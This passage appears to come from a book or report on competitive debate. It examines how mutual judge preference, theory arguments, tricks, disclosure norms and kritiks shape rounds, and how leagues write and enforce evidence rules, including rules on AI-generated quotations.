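Mutual preference judging goes further, because teams can act on the statements before the round begins. Jim Menick, a New York coach who has run judge assignments at several large tournaments, explains the system in Rostrum's *Mutual Judge Preference is a Good Thing* (2013). It works as follows in Lincoln-Douglas debate:

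1. In the week before the tournament, each team grades every judge, usually from 1 (best) to 6 (a strike, meaning that the team refuses that judge). Each grade has a quota.
2. The organisers remove conflicts of interest, such as judges from a team's own school.
3. In each round, software looks for a judge to whom both opponents gave the same grade, and the higher the better.
4. It usually fills the rounds of teams with two losses first, because they are closest to elimination. Teams with one loss come next, then unbeaten teams, then everyone else.
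5. If only one opponent has submitted grades, the software follows those. If neither has, it picks at random.

FGCCFL's *Mutual Preference Judging*, the rules for a Florida high school league's 2024–25 pilot, gives equal ratings priority over high ones. The software will choose a judge whom both teams rated C over one rated A by one team and B by the other, so neither team starts with a judge whom only its opponent wanted.

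That makes an individual round fairer, but it has a different effect over a season. Imagine two fast teams, a slow team and three judges, with these grades:

| Judge | Fast team 1 | Fast team 2 | Slow team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent college debater | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Coach who will vote for either style | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Retired teacher who dislikes speed | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The college debater judges when the two fast teams debate each other, and the coach judges when either of them debates the slow team. The teacher never judges a fast team, so fast teams need not learn to persuade the teacher, and the teacher has no chance to vote against speed. No team has cheated or gained an advantage over an opponent, but the judges who might have discouraged a practice don't see it.

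In the early years, Menick says, the fast "circuit" teams graded judges and the traditional teams often didn't, so the software gave circuit teams their favourites in round after round. He thinks this almost guaranteed success for the circuit style. Tournaments responded by making coaches label their own judges as circuit, traditional or newcomer, so that teams without inside knowledge could grade them. Menick expected that once everyone graded judges, teams with contrasting styles would get middling judges and debaters would have to relearn how to adapt to them.

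His own figures for the following season suggest that this seldom happened. In *Some interesting statistics on MJP in LD* (2014), published by the National Debate Coaches Association, he counted 2,928 preliminary rounds at the Yale, Bronx, Princeton and Columbia tournaments. Both debaters had given the judge a 1 in 2,538 of them, or 87%, and both had given a 2 in another 132. He gives the combined share as 93%, but his counts come to 91%. Both debaters had given the judge a 3 in only about 4% of rounds, and at least half of the pairings at 3 or worse involved debaters who were already out of contention. Debaters who could still advance therefore rarely had to face a judge from the middle of their list.

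The 87% does not show that opponents had similar tastes. Menick's tournaments usually had eight to ten judges in each grade. If each debater gave a 1 to nine judges in a pool of fifty, two debaters choosing at random would share at least one favourite about 86% of the time. Some of those shared favourites would be busy in other rooms, so opponents probably did agree somewhat more than chance, but most of the result could come from having a large pool. The figures also don't show whether preferred judges decide better or worse, or favour particular arguments. To find out, researchers would need to compare these tournaments with similar ones that assigned judges at random.

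The quotas for how many judges a team can rate highly or strike also matter. FGCCFL required teams to rate at least half of the judges A and let them strike at most a tenth. In Menick's tournaments, a debater could put 18% of the judges in the top grade. Quotas like FGCCFL's let a team avoid its worst judges but expose it to a wider range of the rest, and they seem an easy way to limit the problem.

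*NDT Book 2020* (2020), the National Debate Tournament's history of the college championship, reports that mutual preference met significant pushback in the 2010s from people who saw it as a way of excluding perspectives and sparing policy teams from challenges to the wider implications of their arguments. It also says college debate at times felt like two parallel activities, one for traditional policy argument and one for identity politics and challenges to policy debate itself. If the two groups grade the same judges in opposite ways, mutual preference will keep each group in front of the judges it favors.

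### How a style reproduces itself

Many judges in expert formats are former competitors, so a winning style can perpetuate itself. Debaters who win with it go on to coach and judge. They vote for what they recognise as good debating and explain their decisions to students who want to win the next round. Other teams use these judges' published statements to decide what to prepare, and preference systems give the judges more of the important rounds. People who dislike the style stop coming, so fewer of them become judges. This could produce format drift, the gradual return of a practice that a format was founded to exclude, without anyone deciding to bring it back.

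Corbit makes this argument at length, drawing on earlier critics such as David Shepard, who reported in 1973 that some former judges had refused to let their teams compete. His main evidence is the final of CEDA's 2014 national championship, in which Ameena Ruffin and Korey Johnson of Towson University beat Rashid Campbell and George Lee of the University of Oklahoma on a 7–4 vote. The resolution concerned limits on the president's war powers, but both teams argued about what they described as the government's war on black Americans, using rapid speech, rap and critical theory. Corbit examines a transcript of the debate and the eleven judges' published statements.

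Corbit finds that the judges gave debaters a great deal of freedom. Ben Allen's statement begins "Debate is what you make it", and Blake Hallinan wanted the teams to settle the judge's role between themselves. When teams disputed what debate should be, Christopher Kozak did not find appeals to objective rules persuasive. Corbit reports that competitors faced more than 100 judges' statements at the start of the tournament, and that judges could revise them during the event. He concludes that judges who allow this freedom reward teams for playing the game, and that debaters who see the result will copy the winners.

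One round can illustrate this process but cannot establish it. The teams had been developing their arguments for months before they knew who would judge the final, so the eleven statements cannot have shaped most of what they prepared. Similar judges may have shaped it earlier in the season, but Corbit does not follow the teams through the season. He also does not compare the round with a final in which judges held stricter views, and he assesses it while promoting his own alternative, a scoring rubric based on classical rhetoric. He is hostile to the finalists, and some of his readings are strained. For example, Baush had promised to prioritise high-quality evidence, but Corbit treats this as an invitation to read as much as possible. Paul Mabrey, CEDA's president at the time, defended the round, arguing that disputes over how to debate make the activity innovative.

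The vote does not help Corbit much either. With a 7–4 split, 27 of the 55 pairs of judges agreed, or 49%, which is about what coin tosses would give. Two finalists are likely to be close, so this doesn't mean the judges voted at random. The first National Debate Tournament final, in 1947, also split 3–2. Measuring how often judges agree would require panels in many ordinary rounds, including some between unequal teams. But the split does show that a permissive panel did not vote as a bloc.

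There is better evidence that teams copy what wins, which is one part of the process. In 2013 Emporia State University won both the National Debate Tournament and CEDA's championship, arguing a kritik on the affirmative in both finals. Smith, one of the two debaters, says in *The Kritik-Focus Model of Debate* (2021) that the two wins sped up the spread of such arguments about race. His agreement with Corbit that teams copy winning arguments is more convincing because Smith sees the change as progress and Corbit sees it as decline.

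Copying did not lead everyone to the same style. One Georgetown pair won the National Debate Tournament in 2012 and 2014, before and after Emporia's title, and according to the tournament's history, their approach would have fitted many earlier eras. Successful teams can also push against a trend. Rosenbaum and Garvin recall that at the end of the 1970s, when judges heard constant predictions of mass death, Harvard won a national title by arguing that the way a democracy makes its decisions matters at least as much as the number of predicted deaths. They took this as a sign that debate can correct itself, though that may depend on enough judges being willing to vote for the correction.

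It is also uncertain why people left. Corbit blames jargon and technical judging, but Rosenbaum and Garvin describe how even a dedicated debater came to need a large research team, and travel was expensive. A small college might have given up over the judging or for lack of resources. Corbit ends his dissertation by proposing a more useful test, in which organisers would hold two tournaments at the same time, one using his rubric and the other the usual paradigms, and compare the debates. They would need to repeat it over several years, since a change in judging would take that long to affect which debaters come back as judges.

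## Arguments about the rules of the debate

Most of what debaters treat as the rules of debate does not appear in any rulebook. The National Speech & Debate Association's six event rules for policy debate cover the resolution, who may enter, the order and length of speeches, prompting, electronic devices and timekeeping. None covers whether a negative team may propose three rival plans and then abandon two. The Tournament of Champions (TOC, 2025), a national high school contest, publishes a much longer rulebook, but in Public Forum its officials will not reopen the content of a debate or punish a judge for a decision unless someone files a complaint of discrimination or harassment.

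A debater who thinks an opponent is being unfair usually has to persuade the judge during the round, because a judge who decides only on what the debaters said will not step in unasked. The debater has to propose a rule and argue for it in the same few minutes that he or she needs for the assigned topic. In this argument, which debaters call a theory argument, the debater claims that the opponent debated unfairly and should lose for it, whatever the merits of the case.

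There are decent reasons to leave the rules to the debaters. Coaches disagree about what is fair, and tactics change faster than a league can vote on them. Adam Torson, a Lincoln-Douglas coach, criticises much theory debate in *Debate and the Virtue of Intellectual Integrity* (Rostrum, 2013) but still believes theory has an important role in developing the community's norms.

### The parts of a theory argument

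Suppose the negative's first speech in the national health insurance round offers three rival policies: state insurance programmes, a cap on hospital prices and a voluntary public insurer. Debaters call these policies conditional because the negative reserves the right to abandon any of them. Each takes 20 seconds to read and a minute to answer properly. If the negative later abandons two, it will have used 40 seconds of its own time to take up two minutes of the affirmative's.

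The affirmative can object with a theory argument, which normally has four parts:

1. The interpretation is the proposed rule. Here, a negative team may offer only one conditional policy.
2. The violation is what the opponent did to break it. The negative offered three.
3. The standards are the reasons for the rule. Extra policies waste the affirmative's time, and nobody discusses any of them in depth.
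4. The voters are the reasons why the judge should decide the round on this. The judge can't tell who argued better if one side had to waste two minutes, and a loss would discourage other teams from trying the same thing.

The negative can deny the violation or propose its own rule, such as "any number of conditional policies", arguing that legislators also consider many options. It can also accept the rule but dispute the penalty, asking the judge to ignore the extra policies instead of awarding the affirmative the win. Debaters call this dropping the argument, not the debater. Richard Colling attacked the harsher penalty in a 2013 essay in *The National Journal of Speech & Debate* against what he called punishment theory in Lincoln-Douglas debate. In this example, though, the lighter penalty would hardly hurt the negative, which was planning to abandon two of the policies anyway.

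Debaters usually write these arguments in advance. One in *mini-theory file with relevant args for 2k12*, a collection for Lincoln-Douglas, is for use against affirmatives who choose the moral standard for the round and forbid the negative to challenge it. These affirmatives violate the proposed rule, which is that negatives must be allowed to challenge the standard. The first reason for the rule is that debaters would otherwise have to presume one ethical theory true, which stops them from arguing about philosophy and lets the affirmative set the terms. The complaint is sensible, and it is hard to see how else a debater could raise it.

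### Topicality

Topicality has the same structure. The negative defines a word in the resolution, says that the plan falls outside the definition, gives reasons to prefer that definition and asks for the win. Topicality arguments have a stronger basis than most theory arguments because the resolution is a written text that everyone has agreed to debate.

Someone has to decide what the words of a resolution mean. Rosenbaum and Garvin recall that in the 1970s topic writers chose subjects as broad as "national energy policy" to hold interest for a whole year. Negative teams soon had prepared answers to the obvious plans, so affirmative teams chose plans at the edges of the topic, which debaters called squirrels. Some teams justified these plans with obscure dictionary definitions, and debates about topicality, or whether a plan fits the resolution, often became disputes about dictionaries. The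 "spirit of the resolution", the idea that teams should debate what the topic was meant to be about, had little influence at the start of the decade and none by the end.

A squirrel in the current topic might be a plan for the federal government to provide dental insurance to lighthouse keepers. The affirmative would read a definition of "national" as "run by the federal government". The negative would reply that "national" must mean covering the whole nation, since otherwise the affirmative could choose among thousands of tiny schemes and nobody could prepare for them. Most people would agree with the negative, but a judge who has set aside personal opinions must wait for the negative to make this argument, then compare two definitions that may both come from respectable dictionaries. British-derived formats deal with this through rules on who may define the motion and how.

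### How a safeguard became a weapon

A theory argument takes little time to make, but a debater who fails to answer one may lose the round. Lincoln-Douglas shows this best because its speeches vary so much in length. At the Tournament of Champions, the affirmative speaks for six minutes, the negative for seven, the affirmative for four, the negative for six and the affirmative for three. If the negative spends a minute on theory and a careful answer also takes a minute, the negative has used a seventh of its speech and the affirmative must use a quarter of its reply. Even if the affirmative answers well, the negative can usually abandon the theory argument and continue with its others.

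This makes weak complaints worth trying. A theory argument that wins only one round in twenty is still a good choice if the minute of argument about the topic that it replaces would have won fewer than that, even before counting the minute the opponent spends answering it. A debater who thinks like this doesn't need the opponent to have done anything wrong, because there will always be some feature of the opponent's speech to propose a rule against.

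Debaters call such complaints frivolous theory. DebateDrills' *An Argument for Reasonability Pt. 1* (2021) gives the example of a rule requiring affirmatives to put their theory spikes at the beginning of the 1AC, not the end. The 1AC is the affirmative's first speech, and a theory spike is a sentence in it that proposes a rule to block an objection before the negative makes it.

Prepared files make it even easier to argue about the rules. *Comprehensive Theory File* (Anish T, 2022) contains arguments that fairness outweighs education and that education outweighs fairness, and arguments that judges should lean towards the affirmative on theory and that they should lean towards the negative. This isn't dishonest, since debaters prepare both sides of everything, but it means a judge can infer very little from a debater's complaint about unfairness about whether the debater feels wronged.

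### Tricks

*trix are not for kids*, written by a debater who enjoys the style, defines a trick as a quick argument that could end the round if the opponent drops it. Tricks appear almost exclusively in high school Lincoln-Douglas. A well-known trick is "evaluate the debate after the 1AC". At that point only the affirmative has spoken, so a judge who obeys has to vote affirmative. The argument defeats itself, because a judge who stopped listening after the first speech would never find out that the negative had failed to answer it.

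Frivolous theory mainly takes up the opponent's time, but a trick depends on the opponent not noticing it. Anyone who notices "evaluate the debate after the 1AC" can answer it in about five seconds, so debaters hide it in the middle of a dense paragraph and read it quickly. Torson says that students who do this hope to win through an opponent's superficial error, or because the judge is too embarrassed to admit having lost track. He also describes "theory bait", which debaters plant among their other tricks. They usually do something that looks unfair, wait for the opponent to complain, and try to win with a prepared reply.

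*trix are not for kids* makes a better case for tricks than one might expect. Most arguments come from files, so debaters often copy out answers without thinking. Tricks are so small and numerous that writing answers in advance is inefficient, which forces debaters to think on their feet. Tricks also help small schools, because large ones have years of research on ordinary topics but only poor general answers to tricks. Some people also find them fun. The writer concedes that tricks are usually obviously wrong and that many debaters who use them, the writer included, have neglected basic skills. The essay ends by asking readers not to use a speech full of tricks against novices.

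The point about improvisation is probably right for some rounds, but coaches prepare students for tricks as they do for everything else. Debate Hotline, which describes tricks as the most complicated type of debate, has published a file of answers to them for beginners. The argument about small schools also has a problem, because students without a coach are the least likely to have heard of a trick before losing to it.

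### Demands to publish cases

The most successful rule that debaters have enforced through theory is probably disclosure, which requires teams to publish their cases on a shared website before a round. In *case disclosure part 2* (2010), a Lincoln-Douglas coach argued for disclosure using the example of a case the coach detested, about letting non-citizens vote. If the published cases showed that nobody was using it, debaters could forget about it, and if everybody was, they could prepare for it.

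By 2021 open-source disclosure, in which teams publish their full cases and evidence, had spread to Public Forum. Johnson (2021), in *Open-Source Disclosure in PF*, reported a huge rise that year in the number of teams doing this. He thinks it partly offsets large programmes' advantage in coaching and resources, though he also sees drawbacks. The affirmative gives up the advantage of surprise. Equality in Forensics, which publishes a guide for Public Forum debaters, warns that teams may stop doing their own research if they can use other teams' work.

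The guide treats publishing as a personal choice, but also says that many technical judges will readily vote against a team that has not published if the opponents complain. Once a team starts publishing, it has to update its page after every round, or someone will probably make a theory argument against it. No league had voted for the practice, but by then refusing to publish was fairly risky, at least in front of those judges.

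Debaters who have never heard of the disclosure requirement are most at risk. In *effects of disclosure theory on small schools*, a debater remembers finding the website in December of the first year of high school, and having a limited grasp of such arguments tested four months later at a state novice championship. A written rule would at least have been in a place where a beginner might look.

Debaters who agree on a basic rule still argue over its details. DebateDrills says most debaters on the national circuit accept that the affirmative should publish its case 30 minutes before the round. A negative can then propose 31 minutes and complain that the affirmative published at 30. Since both sides agree that publishing early is good, the affirmative will struggle to explain why 30 is better than 31. If 31 wins, the next negative can propose 32.

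### The language barrier

Most spectators would not know the terms used in the last few pages, and in a real round debaters shorten them further and say them at speed. Corbit, drawing on the debate scholar Alan Cirlin, reports that speed and jargon had already made college rounds inaccessible to non-debaters by the mid-1970s. The league that created Lincoln-Douglas did so after a sponsor's executive watched a policy round in 1979 and could not understand it, according to America. Unfortunately, Lincoln-Douglas later became the format most associated with tricks.

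James Paulsen, a law professor, competed in policy debate in the 1970s and later coached in college. When he returned as a volunteer judge three decades later, the Lincoln-Douglas debaters wanted to know whether he had a paradigm. He describes himself that day as the "judge from hell". If a law professor with years of debating experience can be so lost, a parent volunteering for the afternoon has little chance of judging a dispute about spikes.

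Jargon also makes theory hard for outsiders to criticize. An ordinary person could see that a rule about the position of spikes is silly, but could not follow the argument well enough to vote on it. Most of the judges who can follow it learned it as competitors, and some won with it. Torson gives a related example from moral philosophy. An affirmative claimed that its plan to relieve poverty would save 18 million lives a year, and the opponent asked what framework that linked to, meaning which moral theory made the lives count. Torson remarks that people have to be taught to find this question reasonable.

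Some organisers forbid these arguments entirely. The Reagan Foundation's *Ronald Reagan Debate Series Ballot* (2025) tells debaters to avoid jargon and any theory, and gives two points out of five to a speaker whom only people with technical knowledge can understand. A ban removes good complaints along with frivolous ones, so a debater whose opponent is being unfair needs another way to complain.

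### Kritiks and the 2025 college final

A kritik goes further than a theory argument because it can challenge the way people debate in general, as well as an opponent's assumptions or language. It usually has a link (what the opponent said or assumed), an impact (the harm this does), an alternative (what to do instead) and a role of the ballot (what the judge's vote should mean). In the health insurance round, the negative might link to an affirmative card that calls uninsured patients a burden on hospitals. The impact would be that people who talk this way come to treat the sick as costs. The alternative would be to reject that language, and the role of the ballot would be to decide which language a teacher should endorse, since voting affirmative does not insure anyone.

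The final of the 2025 National Debate Tournament was largely about the last of these questions. According to the tournament's *2025 NDT Alumni News* (2025), John Marshall and Graham Revare of Kansas proposed a carbon tax on private jets, frequent business flyers, superyachts and extra homes, starting at $190 or more and doubling every year. They argued that it would prevent catastrophic climate change. Eli T. Louis and Jeremiah Cohn of Binghamton did not contest the tax on its merits. They rejected Kansas's model of debate, which was based on empirical evidence and policy analysis, arguing that it taught no skills useful outside debate, exploited minorities as lives to be saved and ignored the history of Black people's marginalisation in debate and society. They asked the judges to impose a luxury tax on the Kansas debate programme instead, and won 3–2.

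It is hard to say that Binghamton exploited the judges' attention, because the argument was the centre of its case and nobody could have missed it. The round began at 10:35 p.m. and the director announced the result at 2 a.m. Speeches, questions and preparation took at most 92 minutes, which left nearly two hours for the decision and any delays. Binghamton was also on the negative side, so it could not lose on topicality.

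Defenders of such arguments say that the way people debate is worth debating, particularly in front of judges who are also teachers. In Victory Briefs' *Nobody Knows the Trouble I See*, the coaches Alston and Timmons make a similar case about race in Lincoln-Douglas. They respond to an article by three recent high school debaters whom many younger students treat as heroes, and argue that adults in debate have an obligation to call out harms to young people. If debate does harm some of its participants, it is odd to let them raise anything in a round except that harm. Kansas has six national titles, while Binghamton had never before advanced past the round of 16, so an argument about whom the usual model favours was not obviously frivolous.

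The objection is that Binghamton could have said nearly the same thing about almost any plan defended that way. Kansas had presumably spent months on carbon taxes, but the judges decided the final on other grounds. Corbit classes the kritik with spreading as a tactical ploy, and Torson compares debaters who avoid the topic to presidential candidates who respond to an unwelcome question by answering one they prefer. Neither was writing about this final, but it is the kind of case that worries them. A student could often win this way while learning very little about climate policy.

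The official account gives the vote but not the judges' reasons. The three who voted for Binghamton may have agreed with its criticisms or thought that Kansas defended its model badly. Under the test proposed in the section on how judges can be exploited, a practice is exploitation if it would not help in front of a judge who had unlimited time and cared only about the question. Binghamton's argument would count as exploitation under that test because it does not bear on carbon taxes. But this assumes that the question is the resolution, which Binghamton disputed. The round does not provide evidence that would settle this dispute, but a league can do so by declaring what judges are there to decide.

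### Four remedies

Most remedies for frivolous theory try to change what a debater gains or risks by complaining.

The mildest way to discourage frivolous complaints is to change the judge's standard. Under competing interpretations, the judge compares the two proposed rules and votes for the better one, however small the difference. Under reasonability, the judge asks whether the accused debater's conduct was acceptable, even if a slightly better rule exists. If a team published its case 30 minutes ahead and its opponents proposed a 31-minute rule, the team would lose under competing interpretations but could defeat the complaint under reasonability. DebateDrills adds that no round is completely fair. If one side's better resources are worth 20 percentage points and a frivolous complaint corrects one point of unfairness, the round is still badly skewed and the debaters have lost a minute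 of argument about the topic.

Reasonability and competing interpretations both leave the judge some discretion. Reasonability needs a line between tolerable and intolerable conduct, and judges will draw it in different places. *mini-theory file with relevant args for 2k12* replies that competing interpretations needs even more intervention, because the judge must have an idea of what debate as a whole should look like. It also encourages a race to the bottom, since each debater only has to be slightly less abusive than the other. These are good arguments, but debaters have to make them in the round. An accused debater who forgets to ask for reasonability may not get it, and asking uses up more of the four minutes.

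Another remedy is the reverse voting issue, or RVI, which lets the accused win the round by defeating the charge. A false accusation otherwise takes up only a minute of the accuser's speaking time, so the risk of losing the round ought to discourage frivolous complaints. But it also discourages honest ones from debaters who are unsure of winning. RVIs make theory bait more effective too, because a debater can provoke a complaint, beat it with a prepared answer and win without discussing the topic again. Anish T's file contains arguments for and against letting an affirmative win this way on topicality.

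The Tournament of Champions uses a similar penalty more carefully. If a debater accuses an opponent of receiving help from a coach during the round, the matter goes to tournament officials, and an accuser who is wrong or lacks proof loses the debate. The judge must explain this first, and the accuser may withdraw. The penalty works better here because whether somebody sent the opponent a message is a matter of fact, and the accuser can consider the evidence before taking the risk. A debater who complains about 31 minutes is asking the judge to approve a new rule, and can only guess whether the judge will agree.

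Settling the issue early is a more direct way of saving time. NEDA, the National Educational Debate Association, a college league that wants the public to be able to follow its rounds, has done this for topicality:

- The negative may raise topicality only in its first speech, and the affirmative answers in its next one.
- After the cross-examination that follows the second negative constructive, the negative must ask for an immediate ruling, which the judge gives aloud.
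- If the judge agrees with the negative, the debate ends there. Otherwise it continues, and the judge may not vote on topicality later.
- If the judge thinks the negative raised the issue merely to use up the affirmative's time, the negative should lose speaker points.

Settling topicality before the rebuttals stops the negative from using it as a threat throughout them. In high school policy debate, the first affirmative rebuttal lasts five minutes, so a speaker who would have used one minute on topicality gets back a fifth of the speech. But the affirmative still has to answer once, so the negative can still waste some of its constructive speech. The affirmative also gets only one speech on an issue that could end the round. The loss of speaker points may not deter much, because wins matter more and the judge has to guess the negative's motive. Even so, the procedure removes much of the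 reward for a weak topicality argument, and a league could apply it to other theory arguments that come up early. NEDA's judges can also end a round without waiting for a debater to complain when a team makes meaningful argument impossible.

The remaining option is to write the rules down and let officials enforce them. *The State Tournament Debate Rules*, written for a state championship, lets a protest committee issue a warning, order the teams to repeat the round, impose a loss or disqualify someone. Debaters cannot change the rules by agreement, even with the judge's consent, and judges should not encourage them to break the rules. This addresses several faults of theory, because teams know the rules beforehand, complaints take no speaking time, a minor offence can bring a minor penalty, and nobody can win by proposing a slightly different rule, such as 31 minutes instead of 30.

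Having officials enforce the rules works only for conduct that a league can foresee and officials can check. A committee could look up when a team published its case, or count conditional policies. Deciding whether a plan to cover lighthouse keepers' dental care counts as national health insurance would be harder, though officials could do it before the tournament if teams had to submit their plans. A committee could not check whether Kansas's way of debating harms students, and a rule against raising the question would settle it in Kansas's favour before the debate.

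## Rules on quoting and sharing evidence

Officials can check whether a debater quoted a source accurately, so rules about evidence are easier to enforce than rules about fairness. Several leagues have written evidence rules, some with penalties as severe as disqualification, and most of these rules concern cards, the quoted excerpts that debaters read as evidence.

A card has a one-line summary, called the tag, above a passage quoted word for word. The debater highlights the words to read aloud and leaves the rest on the page. Suppose a negative team in the national health insurance round has a card with the tag "Medicare rates close hospitals". The passage, invented for this example, is: "In our model, up to a fifth of rural hospitals could close within ten years if Medicare rates applied at once and states offered no support."

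If the debater highlights only the words "a fifth of hospitals close", the judge does not hear that the figure is an upper limit from a model, covers only rural hospitals, and depends on two conditions. An opponent who reads the whole card can point this out, but has to do so while preparing answers to everything else.

### How a card can mislead

The National Speech & Debate Association lets debaters skip words aloud if the written card contains them and clearly marks what the debater read. It bans ellipses inside a card unless they are in the original, which stops debaters from using them to hide a clause. A card counts as distorted if added or deleted words significantly alter the author's conclusion, for example if someone removes "not". The five-word reading deletes nothing from the written text, so it seems to fall outside this definition, and the affirmative would have to attack it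 as an ordinary argument.

A debater can also end a card just before the sentence in which the author qualifies the claim. Nothing inside the card is missing, so an opponent can discover the problem only by checking the source. The association therefore expects a debater who quotes a book to have the pages before and after the quotation. It also forbids what it calls a straw argument, in which a debater presents a claim as the author's view when the author describes it only to refute it.

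Clipping means claiming to have read all of the highlighted text in a card (a quoted passage of evidence) while skipping some of it. A debater who reads ten cards at 300 words a minute and skips 15 highlighted words in each saves 30 seconds. A judge who reads the cards after the round will give the debater credit for the missing words. Other debaters summarise a source in stronger terms than the author used, or cite a source that does not exist.

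### The formal challenge

The association piloted its evidence rules as an option for tournaments in 2013–14 and added a casebook of example disputes in 2016. Under the 2025–26 manual, a debater can stop a round by formally accusing the opponent of distortion, clipping or using non-existent evidence. The accuser has to make clear that the allegation is formal and name the specific violation. The judge examines the evidence from both sides and decides. The accused team loses if the judge upholds the allegation; otherwise, the accuser loses. On a panel, the judges decide without conferring, and the majority prevails.

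The penalties vary:

| Fault | Penalty | When a team can raise it formally |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete citation, unclear marking, or private correspondence used as evidence | The judge may ignore the evidence, give it less weight, count the fault in the decision or do nothing | No formal allegation |
| Ellipses or a straw argument | Loss and zero speaker points | No formal allegation |
| Clipping | Loss and zero speaker points | During the round |
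| Distortion or non-existent evidence | Loss and disqualification from the tournament | During the round or shortly after it |

The association can also notify the offender's school, take away competition points and revoke membership.

The accuser needs proof. In one of the casebook's examples, a team says that its opponents removed "not" from a card but has no copy of the original, and the association treats the challenge as illegitimate. The accused have an easier task, because they may show the commercial handbook or shared online file from which they got the card. They remain responsible for the card's accuracy, but if the mistake is in the handbook, looking there won't reveal it. The accuser has to find the article itself, which may be behind a paywall, in time to make the challenge.

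As with the reverse voting issue, this penalty makes even a true allegation risky. If a team cares only about this round and has a 60% chance of winning it, the team should make an allegation only if it is more than 60% sure that the judge will agree. A team with a 10% chance need only be more than 10% sure. Strong teams therefore have a reason to let real violations pass, and losing teams have a reason to try weak accusations. Debaters can avoid this risk by criticising the evidence informally, because the judge treats such criticism like any other argument.

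After the round, a coach or judge has 20 minutes to report distorted or non-existent evidence to tournament officials. If the officials reject the complaint, the complaining team receives the loss, which does not deter a team that has already lost.

Tournament of Champions rules allow evidence challenges only before the judge submits a decision, and nobody can appeal the result. Before looking at the evidence, the judge announces whether the round will continue if the accusation fails or the evidence doesn't settle it. The accuser may then withdraw, which is easier on an honest debater who has noticed something odd but isn't yet certain.

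Under the National Debate Tournament's *NDT Petition Process*, each judge in a college debate decides whether a team distorted or falsified evidence and, if so, gives it a loss and the speaker zero points. If at least two judges agree, an appeals subcommittee investigates and votes by secret ballot on whether to bar the team from the elimination rounds. The subcommittee may not consider the team's record, and people whose own teams would benefit may not vote. A mistaken accuser does not automatically lose, but the rules ask people to try to establish intent before making an allegation.

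It is hard to say how common evidence violations are, because these leagues' rulebooks don't report how many allegations debaters make or how many judges uphold. NSDA's *Competition and Rules Leadership Committee November Meeting Minutes* (2025) mention multiple protests that year about spectators allegedly messaging debaters, but give no figures for evidence violations. A count of challenges would probably understate the number of violations, because many debaters who notice one will decide that a challenge isn't worth the risk of losing.

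### Proving that someone skipped words

Clipping is the hardest violation to prove, because an unrecorded speech leaves no proof of which words the debater skipped. The National Debate Tournament's undated *Clipping* defines it as missing five or more words more than once in a speech, or repeatedly missing one or two. Five words take one second at 300 words a minute, so the document requires at least an audio recording as proof. The rule in the petition document sets no word count and excuses unintentional skips.

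College participants may record their debates, but the high school association's (NSDA) rules for its 2026 national tournament barred anyone from recording rounds without its written consent. The association may have had good reasons, since most of the debaters are minors. Without a recording, though, a debater who accuses an opponent of clipping would normally have to rely on what the judge heard, and the judge's ruling is final.

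When debaters send their speeches to everyone in the room, clipping is easier to notice because the judge and opponents can follow the highlighted text as they listen. But the opponents, who have the most to gain from catching it, are usually busy writing their answers.

### Evidence from AI

Generative AI makes it easier to produce plausible fake quotations. NSDA's *High School Event Rules Manual* (2023) already refers to rules on AI for that year's national tournament. At the 2026 tournament, debaters could use AI to find articles and ideas but could not cite it as a source. They also had to be able to produce the original source of anything they quoted or paraphrased.

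In November 2025, the rules committee considered a member's proposal to ban AI from debate altogether. It kept the existing rules, partly because it doubted it could enforce a ban. NSDA's *Board of Directors Spring Minutes* (2026) record that the board agreed in May to set up a working group on AI. The Ohio Speech and Debate Association (OSDA) similarly lets students use AI for research but prohibits AI-written text as evidence.

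The committee's caution seems right. Anyone with the article can check whether it contains the quotation, whereas nobody can tell whether a debater found it with a chatbot. If an AI system invented the passage, it counts as non-existent evidence, and the debater can't blame the software, because the association makes debaters responsible for material they did not research themselves. However, evidence is checked only if somebody asks to see it. A fast speech may contain dozens of cards, and opponents will probably inspect only those that seem important or suspicious.

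### Who pays for checking

Leagues disagree about whose time should be used when a team asks to see its opponents' evidence. In Public Forum, each team has three minutes of preparation time. The TOC requires teams to hand over the full card immediately on request. Until they do, the requesting team can prepare without using its own allowance. If opponents take a minute to find each of three cards, the requesting team doubles its preparation time. This gives teams a reason to keep their evidence in order, but also a reason to ask for cards they don't need. The TOC instructs judges to discourage teams from exploiting the system, and strongly recommends sending evidence before each speech.

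NCFCA (2024), a Christian league, lets debaters request evidence only during their own speech, cross-examination or preparation time. This stops teams from requesting evidence to gain extra time, but it also means that honest checking uses up a team's own time, which helps opponents who misuse evidence.

The National Speech & Debate Association has not specified whose time counts while a team produces a requested card, and its rules committee acknowledged that teams could exploit this. The committee considered giving teams one free minute to produce the card, or requiring them to share all evidence before the speech, also with one free minute. It postponed the decision for a year to gather more opinions. Sharing in advance seems better for catching errors, because opponents don't have to guess which card to ask about. But it would weaken one reason to speak clearly, as speech documents do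 in policy debate.

### Doing without cards

Some formats let debaters put evidence into their own words, and others keep printed evidence out of the room.

| Policy | What it prevents | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Full quotation, with the source open to inspection | Misquotation, if somebody checks | Clipping, selective highlighting and fast reading |
| Paraphrase, with the source available on request | Speeches that consist mostly of quotations | Overstated claims, and more of them than opponents can check |
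| No printed evidence in the round | Clipping and reading prepared evidence at speed | Misremembered or invented facts that nobody can check in time |

Public Forum, which is meant for ordinary citizens as judges, has long allowed paraphrase so that speeches sound natural. Instead of reading the hospital card, a debater could say, "Researchers expect a fifth of rural hospitals to close at Medicare rates." That is much easier to follow, but it presents the model's upper limit as an expectation and leaves out both conditions. An opponent could have found the missing words on a card, but with a paraphrase has to ask for the article, find the relevant lines and compare them with a sentence the debater has already spoken.

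Paraphrasing also lets a debater cite more sources without speaking faster. At 150 words a minute, a four-minute Public Forum speech has room for eight 75-word cards and nothing else. The hospital paraphrase is 12 words long, so 50 sentences of that length would fit. No debater fills a whole speech this way, but even 15 sourced claims are more than two opponents can check in three minutes. The policy was meant to help lay listeners, but the pleasant, conversational speeches it gives them are unusually hard to verify.

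The leagues have responded by making debaters show where a paraphrase comes from. Under the NSDA's *Debate Evidence Rules* (2015), a paraphrase without an original source counted as non-existent evidence. The association now also requires debaters to mark the specific lines they paraphrase. Previously, the TOC explains, a team could point to an entire book or article. Read literally, the new rule could disqualify a debater who has the right article but hasn't marked the lines, while a debater who deliberately skips words in a card risks only losing the round. A debater who produces the missing evidence within 20 minutes may avoid disqualification but still loses the round.

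For the 2024–25 season, Stoa, a league for home-schooled students, added rules on summarising evidence. Debaters began to treat summaries as another type of evidence, which the league had not intended, and it then revised the rules. College debaters have to say aloud that they are paraphrasing and also mark it on the page, which at least tells the judge that the words are the debater's own.

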